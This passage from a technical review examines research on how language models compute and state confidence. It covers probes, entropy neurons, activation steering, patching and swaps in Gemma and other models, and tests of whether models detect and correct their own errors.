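A question-by-question analysis supported the same conclusion. The researchers measured the average distance from each of 38,581 test questions to its 100 most similar training questions. The greater this distance, the closer the estimate tended to be to consistency relative to accuracy (*r* = 0.49).

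Early in training, confidence followed output consistency on both training and test questions. With further training on academic or medical questions, it came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test questions. In these subjects, the network later learned mostly how the original model had performed on particular questions.

Output consistency is easy to calculate from the scores at the end of the network, so a probe placed there might simply be reading it from those scores. To check, Yax and colleagues retrained all the models with the probe halfway through. The overall correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Consistency tracking on academic and medical questions was almost unchanged (−0.13), while the advantage of accuracy on arithmetic nearly disappeared (+0.02). The network can evidently predict how concentrated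 its answers will be well before the layers that produce them. But the adapters in the first half were twice as large as before, so the result shows what those layers can learn, not necessarily what they did in the original model.

### First-person and third-person knowledge

Yax and colleagues interpret consistency tracking as a form of first-person metacognition, in which the model reads a property of its own state. Because that property exists for any question, the skill generalises. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, in which the model learns how well it does on certain kinds of question, much as an outside observer could from its past results.

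A record of past results alone can't easily explain the arithmetic result. Knowing that a model is right on 45% of easy multiplications does not identify which ones it gets right. A correlation of 0.99 on individual questions, including confident errors, requires either that the model's mistakes be very regular or that the adapted network have some knowledge of the right answer. The adapters were trained on 108,000 arithmetic questions with targets that depended on the right option, so they may have learned to do some of the arithmetic. That would also explain why accuracy tracking needed the second half of the network. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the adapted network would then have a partly separate source of evidence about the answer, but that source would come from the researchers' training.

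The first-person interpretation needs its own control, because a predictor that saw only the question text might also learn which questions produce concentrated answers. If the adapted network reads its own state, it should predict its own consistency better than another model's. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models could test this with consistency as the target instead of accuracy.

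Even if the interpretation is right, a model reading its own answer distribution could be making a first-order judgement, because the same option probabilities determine both the answer and its consistency. A second-order judgement requires evidence that the decision did not use, and first-person access, which concerns only where a signal comes from, does not guarantee such evidence. The failure to predict below-chance accuracy on medical questions suggests that no such evidence was available in that case.

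However, the design could not have revealed every kind of second-order judgement, because the models estimated their accuracy before answering. They had no answer to inspect and no later evidence to add. A model that fails to predict an error might still detect it after answering.

Yax and colleagues argue that a model may be unable to detect some of its errors from internal signals. If a falsehood appeared often enough in the training text, the model can hold it as firmly as a true belief, and both would then produce the same signal. They cite Caziot and Mamassian's experiments, in which human confidence also followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy. But a firmly held false belief may still conflict with what else the model has learned. In the Volvo B58 example, a score from the model's internal state favoured the right manufacturer. Cheang and colleagues' probe also scored above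 chance on association-driven errors. Both read-outs were trained on correct answers, so these results do not show that the model could find the error unaided. They do count against the claim that true and false beliefs produce the same internal signal.

### Whether trained confidence transfers

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to write better confidence scores, so the elicitation format was the same before and after training. The training questions were academic, mathematical and trivia questions. On new questions from the same datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by an average of 0.17. On GSM8K, for instance, it rose from 0.53 to 0.76, while calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. On medical, legal and common-misconception questions absent from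 training, the AUROC rose by only 0.05. The models' accuracy hardly changed, so better answers cannot explain the gains.

The training targets were based on consistency. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers and found the share that matched the most common one. The target confidence was the average accuracy of all questions with the same level of agreement, plus a little noise. A question to which the model always gave the same wrong answer therefore received the same target as one it always got right. When the researchers used the raw agreement scores as targets instead, AUROC stayed about the same, but calibration error was 0.27 higher. Converting agreement to average accuracy thus corrected the scale of the confidence scores but did not teach the models to recognise consistent errors.

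The limitation should matter most on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a model may be consistently wrong. There, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC improved from 0.67 to 0.73, but its calibration error grew from 0.10 to 0.18. On the medical and legal questions, both measures improved. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned to report agreement, but one dataset is not enough to establish the cause.

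Steyvers and colleagues also tested transfer between two ways of expressing confidence. In one task, the model rated its confidence in a single answer. In the other, it chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on either task alone did not reliably improve performance on the other. Training on both raised the AUROC of single ratings in new domains by a further 0.03 for each model. However, Llama was then slightly worse at comparing questions than when it was trained on comparisons alone.

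The researchers take the lack of transfer as evidence that the model learns two separate routines instead of improving one shared signal. But fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to express an existing signal in a particular format, so both tasks could still share that signal. In Yax and colleagues' experiments, consistency tracking appeared early, which fits this explanation because a model should quickly learn to report a signal it already computes.

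## Intervening on activations to find where stated confidence comes from

If fine-tuning teaches a model to express a confidence signal it already has, that signal should influence the model's behaviour even without the training. Probes can't test this, so researchers have altered activations, first to find what controls a model's token probabilities and later to trace where its stated confidence comes from.

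### Neurons that regulate token probabilities

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies a few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that change the model's confidence in its next token, usually without changing which token is most likely. A neuron is a single MLP unit that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The vectors these neurons add are unusually large, but they lie in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero.

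These neurons work through LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by the spread of its values just before the output step. When one of these neurons is active, the spread grows, so LayerNorm shrinks the whole vector, including the parts that the output matrix does use. The logits then move closer together. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Halving the logits changes the probabilities to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, but the first token is still the most likely.

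To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average while holding the LayerNorm scale fixed. The replacement had a much smaller effect than when the scale could change. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference. The researchers call the neurons whose effect shrank "entropy neurons" and found them in several other models, including Llama-2 7B.

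Entropy neurons can limit a model's loss from confident mistakes. The researchers had GPT-2 Small read 100-token passages, each repeated once. The model becomes very confident during the repetition because it can copy. Holding one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first reading cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident. When the researchers disabled attention heads that detect repetition, the neuron became much less active.

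Later work supports this account. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), removing the three strongest of these neurons had almost no effect on versions of GPT-2 Medium retrained to run without LayerNorm. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Copying Modulation* that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt when the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *INTRYGUE* (2026), removing entropy neurons lowered the entropy of a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions, while removing random neurons changed it very little.

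None of these experiments asked a model how sure it was, so they don't show whether stated confidence depends on the probabilities that entropy neurons adjust. Those probabilities are used to calculate log-probability confidence, and entropy neurons might contribute to the late correction that Joshi and colleagues observed.

### Stored in advance or computed on request

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues asked when a model computes the confidence it states and what that confidence represents. The model might evaluate its answer only when asked for a rating, or it might evaluate it earlier and retrieve the stored result. In either case, the rating could reflect only the token probabilities or include other information as well.

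Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions, such as "What is the name for a hare's nest?" (the answer is "form"). In an earlier run, the model answered 77.4% of the questions correctly. The researchers then placed each question and answer in a new prompt that asked for a rating. The table shows the positions in the prompt that matter for the experiments.

| Position | Token | What precedes it |
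|---|---|---|
| Pre-answer position | The colon after "Answer" | The question |
| Answer | "form" | The question |
| Post-answer position | The newline after "form" | The question and answer |
| Control position | The token after that newline | The question and answer |
| Rating position | The colon after the final "Confidence" | Everything, including the request and the ten rating categories |

More than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the post-answer position from the rating position. Each rating category begins with a different token, so a single prediction at the rating position shows which category the model gives the highest probability.

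Since attention can't look ahead, the model must have computed any confidence information at the post-answer position before it read the request for a rating. It is less certain that the model computes this information while writing an answer, because in these experiments it was reading one. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter, since a transformer reaches the same internal state whether it wrote the preceding text or received it. This is true if the text is identical, but the two prompts differed. The prompt that produced the answers put the confidence instructions at the start, while the rating prompt refers at the start to "an answer you previously provided". The experiments therefore show that confidence information is available before the request, but not that the model computes it in ordinary conversation, where there is no sign that an evaluation is coming.

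### Changing the state after the answer

The researchers first built a steering vector by averaging the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector can't simply be the difference between right and wrong answers. They then added or subtracted this vector at one position and one layer while Gemma rated 200 other answers, half from the top three confidence categories and half from the bottom three.

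At the post-answer position, adding the vector raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering also worked at the rating position, but its effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. This order would be expected if confidence information forms after the answer and then moves to where the model states it. Steering had no effect at the control position, at the pre-answer position or at the first token of the answer. It worked at the last token of the answer, but that token is part of the answer, so the researchers could not separate a change in confidence from a change in the answer's meaning.

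The researchers used patching to test whether the state at one position is enough to restore a rating. On 200 answers that Gemma had rated highly, they replaced the answer tokens with averages from other trials, and the ratings fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original state at a single position and layer. Restoring the post-answer position at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% at the control position. At that rate, a rating that had dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 would rise to about 0.27. Restoring the rating position in the late layers recovered almost all the lost confidence, but the model produces the rating directly from that state, so this result is weak evidence of where the confidence came from.

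Ablating the post-answer state disrupted the model's confidence ratings on some trials, with the largest effect at layer 25, while ablating the control position had no effect.

Interventions like these can change behaviour merely by pushing a model into a state it would never normally reach. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared the altered states with the natural variation between trials. They conclude that all the interventions stayed within the normal range, but their figures show that the stronger steering did not. The states it produced had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 with the original states, while 95% of natural pairs were at 0.998 or above. The result at the control position is more reassuring, because the same steering moved the state there about as far without affecting the ratings.

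### Swapping states between answers

The post-answer state might hold the answer and no specific information about confidence. Damaging or restoring it could then affect the rating just as damaging or restoring the answer would. To test this, the researchers took the post-answer state from one trial (the donor) and inserted it into another (the recipient), leaving the recipient's question and answer unchanged.

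The researchers compared swaps between answers with different levels of confidence to swaps between answers with similar levels. Every swap inserts a state from an unrelated question, so disruption alone should have the same effect in both cases. But a low-confidence donor lowered the ratings of high-confidence answers, and a high-confidence donor raised the ratings of low-confidence ones, by more than the swaps between answers with similar confidence could explain. The effect peaked at layer 26. They matched donors and recipients on length, but Gemma had given only 221 low ratings, so they reused some of those trials to reach the 400 they needed.

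The swaps show that the post-answer state carries information general enough to influence the rating of an unrelated answer, but this information may not be an evaluation of the donor's answer. If Gemma rates answers about famous people higher, information about fame in the donor's state could also raise the recipient's rating. Earlier probing results make this a serious possibility, since the subject's popularity on Wikipedia predicted most of Llama's factual errors almost as well as a probe did. Matching donors and recipients on the popularity of their subjects would help separate confidence from familiarity.

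### The route from answer to rating

To trace how the information travels, the researchers blocked attention between selected positions and counted how often the model's rating changed. The table gives approximate results for the prompt with ten categories.

| Blocked attention | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Rating position to the question and answer | 10% |
| Rating position to the control position | 10% |
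| All later tokens to the post-answer position | 20% |
| All later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but with the post-answer position still able to read it | 20% |
| All later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| The same, but with the post-answer position still able to read it | 40% |

Cutting the rating position off from both the question and the answer had no more effect than cutting it off from an irrelevant token, so it makes little direct use of either. The post-answer position is an important relay, because the share of changed ratings fell from 70% to 40% when only that position had access to the whole answer.

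But the remaining 40% of trials leave open whether confidence is stored in advance. In those trials, the rating changed because the other tokens could no longer get information from the answer. Many of these tokens belong to the instructions, and some come after the request to judge "how likely the answer above is to be correct". The model could do part of the evaluation at these tokens, only once asked, and pass the result to later tokens. The test at the rating position cannot rule this out because it covers only the last token of the prompt.

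With the ten-category prompt, the researchers found no direct path from the post-answer position to the rating position. They suspected that the long instructions gave the information indirect routes, so they wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. With this prompt, blocking the direct path changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for the control, and the effect peaked at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the post-answer position from reading the answer changed about 20% of ratings, and that effect peaked at layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers again suggests that information moves from the answer to the post-answer position and then to the rating.

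Kumaran and colleagues accept that their effects are partial. They describe retrieval of stored confidence as the dominant mechanism but not the only one, and note that model behaviour often comes from many overlapping processes. Restoring one position at one layer could hardly undo damage everywhere else. These points explain why the effects are incomplete, but they do not show that the stored signal contributes more than the other pathways combined.

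### What the stored signal contains

To find out whether stated confidence just repeats log-probability confidence, the researchers calculated six measures from the log-probabilities of the answer tokens: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, along with the values for the first and last tokens. They fitted one regression that predicted Gemma's ratings from these measures and another that also used the activations at the post-answer position. The difference between the two gives the variance that only the activations explain:

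$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-prob}}$$

The six log-probability measures together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, no more than the minimum log-probability did alone. Activations from layer 40 explained a further 38%.

The log-probabilities came from the earlier run, which used a different prompt, but the mean log-probability explained even less of the variance in Gemma's ratings from that run (4.9%) than in its ratings from the later one (8.4%). The change of run therefore does not seem to explain why the log-probabilities did poorly. The ratings were only moderately stable. Ratings of the same answers in the two runs had a correlation of 0.63, so one set explained about 40% of the variance in the other.

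The 38% figure measures how much information is available at the post-answer position, not how much the model uses. It also depends on how the researchers fitted the regression, since a separate analysis with a different setting decoded about 75% of the variance from the same position. The figure comes from layer 40, well past layers 21 to 25, where steering worked best, and layers 30 to 36, where the rating position appears to retrieve the information. Attention reads only states at its own depth, so retrieval at layers 30 to 36 can't have used the state at layer 40, though much of the content may be the same because the residual stream carries information to later layers.

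The model's state at the pre-answer position produces the probabilities for the first token of the answer. If the confidence rating came directly from that state, changing the state should change the rating. Steering, patching and ablation at this position all had no effect on the rating, and a probe on the state explained only about 20% of the variance in the ratings.

### Other prompts and models

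The main pattern held when Gemma gave ratings from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On MMLU, where Gemma gave mostly high ratings, the swaps worked mainly in one direction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from a different company, also showed effects at the post-answer position and, at later layers, at the rating position. Steering had a weaker effect on Qwen than on Gemma. Qwen also used a narrower range of ratings, so the researchers had to compare answers it rated "Likely" and "Unlikely", which are much closer together than Gemma's extremes.

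Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, was a harder test because it writes out its reasoning before answering. Patching the post-answer position restored a substantial part of the lost confidence, and swaps shifted the ratings, again mostly upwards. But ablating the post-answer position had no more effect than ablating the control position.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to copies of the information elsewhere. A probe decoded the eventual rating better as Magistral's reasoning progressed, and at the last reasoning token it did about as well as at the post-answer position. The model could therefore have used the reasoning when the post-answer state was missing. Removing both the information in the reasoning and the post-answer state would test this explanation. Without that test, the Magistral results show that the post-answer state can influence a rating, but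 not that it is necessary. About 92% of the ratings were also "Almost certain", which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Whether the signal is second-order

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. They consider this more consistent with a second-order model than with a read-out of token probabilities. They have good evidence that Gemma does not simply look up the probabilities of its answer tokens, but their inference from this to a second-order model is less secure.

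Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the first-order signal. If Gemma gives "JFK" and "Kennedy" a probability of 0.45 each, its log-probability confidence in "JFK" is 0.45, although it puts 0.9 on the same person. A stated confidence of 90% would then seem to contain extra information, when it might only be the sum of the probabilities of the two wordings. The six measures also leave out the alternatives the model considered, and a linear regression misses nonlinear relationships. Semantic entropy would be a stronger first-order measure to compare with the activations.

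The best reply to this objection is that intervening at the pre-answer position had no effect. However, that position concerns only the first token of the answer, and the rest of the answer was already in the prompt. At the post-answer position, the model has access to both the question and the answer, so it could recompute how expected the answer was. The confidence rating would then rest on the same evidence as the choice of answer, even if the model never went back to the state that produced that choice.

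A post-decisional model also fits a signal that appears after the answer, because further processing of the question could add to the original evidence. But in such a model, confidence is still based on all the evidence behind the choice, so it should predict correctness at least as well as log-probability confidence does. Gemma's stated confidence did slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75 for the mean log-probability. This counts against a simple post-decisional model, unless Gemma loses information when it converts its internal state into one of ten categories.

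The most important objection is that the variance analysis predicts Gemma's ratings, not whether its answers are correct. If Gemma gave low ratings to all its answers about sport, regardless of how often they were correct, the post-answer activations would explain variance that log-probabilities miss, and swapping them would carry the bias to other answers, but neither result would mean that Gemma had evaluated anything. Second-order confidence based on partly separate evidence should help predict which answers are correct even after accounting for log-probabilities. Kumaran (2026) later tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* and found that the part of stated confidence unrelated to log-probabilities predicted correctness barely better than chance.

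Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that second-order confidence can be biased. For example, people often become more confident in an option because they chose it. A biased evaluation of an answer can still count as second-order, but that gives little reason to trust the ratings. They also cite evidence that the post-answer position contributes to error detection, which is a more direct test of the second-order account.

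*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models store summaries of a passage's sentiment at commas and full stops, which carry no sentiment of their own. With no tokens in between, the summary mattered 0.29 times as much as the original phrase, but with 22 it mattered 1.15 times as much. This makes it more plausible that models store confidence information at the newline after an answer. It also suggests that the information might collect there through a general tendency to summarise, without any mechanism specialised for self-assessment.

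### Evidence from other groups

Research by other groups supports the claim that stated confidence is separate from correctness more clearly than the claim that confidence is stored after the answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 with about 3 billion parameters. The models answered a question and then rated their answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the prompt with the correct one and measured how the model's preference for high ratings over low ones changed. They focused on cases where this replacement sharply lowered confidence and looked for the components responsible at the rating position.

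A small set of components in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the effect, and largely the same components mattered across three collections of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. In Qwen, these components overlapped little with the ones that retrieve the answer, which fits the claim that stating confidence is a different computation from answering.

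However, the components did not respond to whether the answer was true. In one example, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers replaced this with the correct answer ("politician"), a plausible wrong one ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Across many questions, correct replacements reduced the preference for high ratings by 8.5 logits, plausible wrong ones by 7.7 and unrelated ones by 8.7. If confidence measured how well an answer fits the question, the unrelated phrases should have caused by far the largest drop. The models seem instead to have been confident in whatever answer they had given.

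This conclusion applies to the cases that Zhao and colleagues selected. In other cases, the correct answer raised the model's confidence and the ten most important components were all different, so some pathways may be sensitive to truth. The researchers also worked only at the rating position, so the components they found might convert a stored signal into a rating. Inserting the correct answer and then patching the post-answer position would show whether the stored signal is equally insensitive to truth.

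Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also changed stated confidence by steering. On mathematics questions, Mistral-7B's average confidence rating was 64.7 without steering and ranged from 23.1 to 99.0 as they varied the strength and direction of the steering vector. They built the vector from prompts that told the model to express different levels of confidence, so it may partly represent an instructed tone. The models also rated their confidence before answering, so the experiment can't show what happens when they rate it afterward.

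Miao and Ungar used separate probes for stated confidence and accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and found that the probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. They take this to mean that the model has internal information about when it is likely to be wrong that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. The angle between two probes is weak evidence for this, because probes with different directions can still make correlated predictions when the activations are correlated. When Miao and Ungar instead compared differences between average activations, the similarity was 0.26. It fell to −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, which suggests that the relationship depends heavily on how the model is asked for its confidence.

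Gemma 3 27B's confidence ratings are informative enough to trace back through the network, but the same experiments on a weaker model might have little information to trace. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which stated confidence was close to chance, although probes had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions.

In reasoning models, stated confidence can also come from the written reasoning. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it gave an answer and then a rating, but that its ratings improved greatly when they forced it to reason at length before answering. A separate model that saw only this reasoning arrived at similar levels of confidence. The rating could therefore be based on the text, such as how many alternatives the model considered, without privileged access to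 its internal state. The same may be true of Magistral, whose confidence information accumulated as it reasoned. Having another model rate Magistral's answers from the written reasoning alone would show how much of its stated confidence can be recovered from the text.

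## Testing whether models detect their own errors

Asking a model to judge whether its answer is wrong tests self-evaluation more strictly than asking how confident it is. In Kumaran and colleagues' error-detection experiments, the model always writes its most probable next token (greedy decoding). If its confidence only repeated those probabilities, it would always rate the chosen token above any alternative and have no grounds for preferring another answer. Kumaran and colleagues therefore treat error detection as a sign of a second-order system, following Fleming and Daw's argument about two-way choices.

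This argument is weaker for answers with several tokens. Suppose a model gives "San" a probability of 0.5 and "Los" 0.4. After "San" it divides its probability among several cities, with 0.4 for "Diego", while after "Los" it gives "Angeles" 0.95. Greedy decoding produces "San Diego", which has an overall probability of 0.20, even though "Los Angeles" has 0.38. A first-order signal computed over whole answers could favour the answer the model did not give. The answers in these experiments were typically one to three tokens long, so this could sometimes happen.

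A first-order signal can also suggest that an answer is wrong without suggesting a better one, because even the most likely of many answers may have a low probability. A model could therefore reject some of its own answers using only a first-order signal. Ruling this out requires showing that the model's verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones better than its token probabilities do.

### Self-correction without feedback

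Early attempts to have models correct themselves were discouraging. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports Huang and colleagues' finding that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse by trying. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful self-correction from prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

Newer models do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revisit their answers without tools or feedback. On one task, finding values that satisfy a logical formula, answers are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on this task and changed no right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the same model changed 12.75% of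 its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy hardly changed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports gains from unaided revision, but the gains were steadier when models could consult outside sources.

Revising answers can raise a model's accuracy even if the model can't tell which ones are wrong. In Stav and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20% when it answered again after a written critique. It went from right to wrong on 8.5% of the questions and from wrong to right on 15%. A model that threw out most of its answers and tried again could produce this pattern if its second attempts were better on average.

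Counting detected errors can also mislead. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, showed three older models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 called 82% of its wrong solutions incorrect but fixed only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and fixed 29%. Li concludes that detection and correction are largely independent. But the detection test included only wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5 might have rejected correct ones nearly as often, in which case its *d′* would be close to zero.

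Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, then checked whether the model reached the right answer. Across 14 models, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of this gap, so the models were evidently able to correct these errors but did not do so unprompted.

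Planted errors are a poor test of a first-order account, however, because the model's own probabilities may already have favoured the right answer. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

### Gemma's verdicts on its own answers

Kumaran and colleagues studied a model's own errors. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions without reasoning and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, the researchers then showed it each question with its answer and asked for a one-letter verdict, Y or N. Finally, they showed it the question, its answer and its verdict, and asked for the answer it now judged correct.

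Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The reported significance test implies that about 310 wrong answers became right and about 40 right ones became wrong. Kumaran and colleagues argue that random variation can't explain the gain, because greedy decoding involves no random draws. They attribute it to an evaluation that uses the model's knowledge differently than answering does.

But the prompts also differed. The first prompt forbade reasoning, while Gemma's final answers often contained it, and written reasoning can improve an answer even if the model never noticed an error. To measure how much of the gain depends on checking, the researchers could ask the questions again in the final prompt's format, without the first answer or the verdict.

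Gemma's verdicts on its own answers are better evidence. Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.67. Log-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.76, which corresponds to a *d′* of only about 1.0 if the confidence values for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal variance. Under that assumption, a confidence cut-off that rejected 2% of the right answers would reject about 15% of the wrong ones, compared with the 32% that Gemma rejected.

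One of the regressions supports the same conclusion. Average log-probability alone predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding whether the answer was right raised this to 0.766. Among answers with similar token probabilities, Gemma was therefore more likely to reject the wrong ones.

Kumaran and colleagues place more weight on a comparison within the wrong answers. Log-probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which errors Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.481), while stated confidence predicted this with an AUROC of 0.737. The researchers take this difference as evidence against a first-order account. A supplementary table gives different values, 0.530 and 0.703, but they lead to the same conclusion.

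The comparison shows that Gemma's ratings and verdicts share something that its token probabilities lack. But all the answers in the comparison are wrong, so what they share may be unrelated to correctness. Both could, for example, be less favorable when a name is unfamiliar. Kumaran later proposed that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer.

Gemma also judged planted wrong answers to 1,929 questions, with the prompt attributing each answer to a "candidate". It approved 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones. These rates suggest that Gemma compares the answer with the question. They are weaker evidence of whether it can catch its own mistakes, because its token probabilities would usually have favoured a different answer from the start.

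### What the probe predicts

The researchers then trained linear probes on the state at the post-answer position, before the request for a verdict. The printed prompt also begins with the question and does not mention checking until after the answer. This makes the test cleaner than the earlier one on stated confidence, whose prompt referred at the start to an answer the model had given.

The table shows AUROCs for the probe at layer 30 and for a predictor that combines the available behavioural measures, such as log-probability and stated confidence.

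| What is predicted | Answers included | Behavioural measures | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict | All 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Gemma's verdict | The 1,764 wrong ones | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma changes its answer | The 1,764 wrong ones | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the new answer is right | The 856 wrong ones it changed | 0.475 | 0.614 |

A separate plot of the probe's scores gives 0.892 for the verdict on wrong answers, instead of 0.958. The plotted scores may come from a probe trained on all the answers.

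The figures for the verdict measure how well the model's state predicts what it will say about its answer, not how well it knows when it is wrong. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. The network has largely computed its verdict before anyone asks for one, but that verdict is often mistaken, and Gemma approves two-thirds of its errors.

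### Predicting which errors a model can fix

Gemma rejected 540 of the 1,764 wrong answers and changed 528 of those 540. It also changed about 330 of the wrong answers it had approved. In both groups, roughly a third of the new answers were right. The verdict therefore influenced whether Gemma tried again but not whether the new attempt succeeded. Stated confidence did not predict success either (0.524).

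The probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.614. Kumaran and colleagues conclude from this that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. With 856 cases, about a third of them successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.66.

The probe did better than chance, but a control that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer scored 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer was correct. Kumaran and colleagues do not specify which answers this control covered. If it covered the same 856 cases, surface features of the text could explain most of the probe's advantage over guessing.

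General knowledge of the question is another possible explanation. If Gemma gives the right answer in 12 of 20 random samples, a second attempt has a good chance of success even without a signal about the particular error. To test this, the researchers added the share of right answers in 20 samples to the behavioural measures. The probe still improved the prediction, from 0.915 to 0.934. But the starting figure is so high that the test probably included all the answers, most of which were right at first and stayed right. The result therefore doesn't rule out this explanation for the 856 changed errors.

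The probe predicted successful correction much better when the answers were planted, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the larger and more varied set of changed answers helped the probe. A simpler explanation is that, after rejecting a planted answer, Gemma can succeed by repeating its original answer. The probe then only has to predict whether Gemma can answer the question correctly, which Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) estimates could do before a model answered.

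The result also held for Qwen 2.5 7B on trivia (0.679) and for Gemma on MNLI (0.862), a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. But a probe trained on trivia scored only 0.547 on MNLI, and one trained on MNLI scored 0.477 on trivia. If the model has a signal for errors it can fix, the form of that signal seems to depend on the task. The post-answer state contains some information about whether a second attempt will succeed, but there is only weak evidence that this information is about the error rather than the question.

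### Restoring and removing the post-answer state

To test whether Gemma's verdicts depend on the post-answer state, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer tokens with averages in 1,000 trials. This lowered *d′* from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original state at the post-answer position at layer 30 raised *d′* to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the last answer token at layer 15 recovered all of the loss. Restoring either of two later positions had no effect, even though probes could decode the verdict there.

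However, removing the post-answer state from an intact run changed almost nothing at any layer. Removing the last answer token's state at layer 27 lowered *d′* to 0.82, and removing both states lowered it to 0.31.

Such a mismatch is common when a network holds the same information in two places. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares this to an OR gate, which works as long as either input does. Restoring one input is enough to rescue the behaviour, and removing only one does no harm. Kumaran and colleagues explain their results this way, proposing that the last answer token and the post-answer position both carry the evaluation. Removing both causes extra damage, which fits this explanation.

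It is also consistent with the post-answer position playing a less central role. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which take over a task only when the components that normally do it fail. If the post-answer state is a backup, it may contribute little to the model's verdicts when the usual components are working.

Another possibility is that the post-answer state simply holds a copy of the answer. Averaging the answer tokens left Gemma with no answer to judge, so restoring the post-answer state could have rescued its verdicts by supplying the answer for later tokens to evaluate. Kumaran and colleagues accept that the last answer token mixes the answer with any evaluation of it. They consider the post-answer position cleaner because it is not part of the answer, but it still has access to the answer and could hold a copy. Swapping post-answer states between trials, as in their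 earlier study of stated confidence, would help distinguish an evaluation from a copy.

Averaging the answer tokens lowered Qwen's *d′* only from 1.44 to 0.83, so the model could still partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones without access to their content. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the question alone indicates how difficult it is. More than half of Qwen's apparent ability to detect errors could therefore come from judging the question's difficulty.

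### The effect of a model's own choice

Unlike its rivals, Fleming and Daw's second-order model predicts that making a choice changes confidence in that choice. This is hard to test in people, who usually remember what they chose, but a researcher can delete a language model's answer from its prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues did this in a 2025 preprint, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

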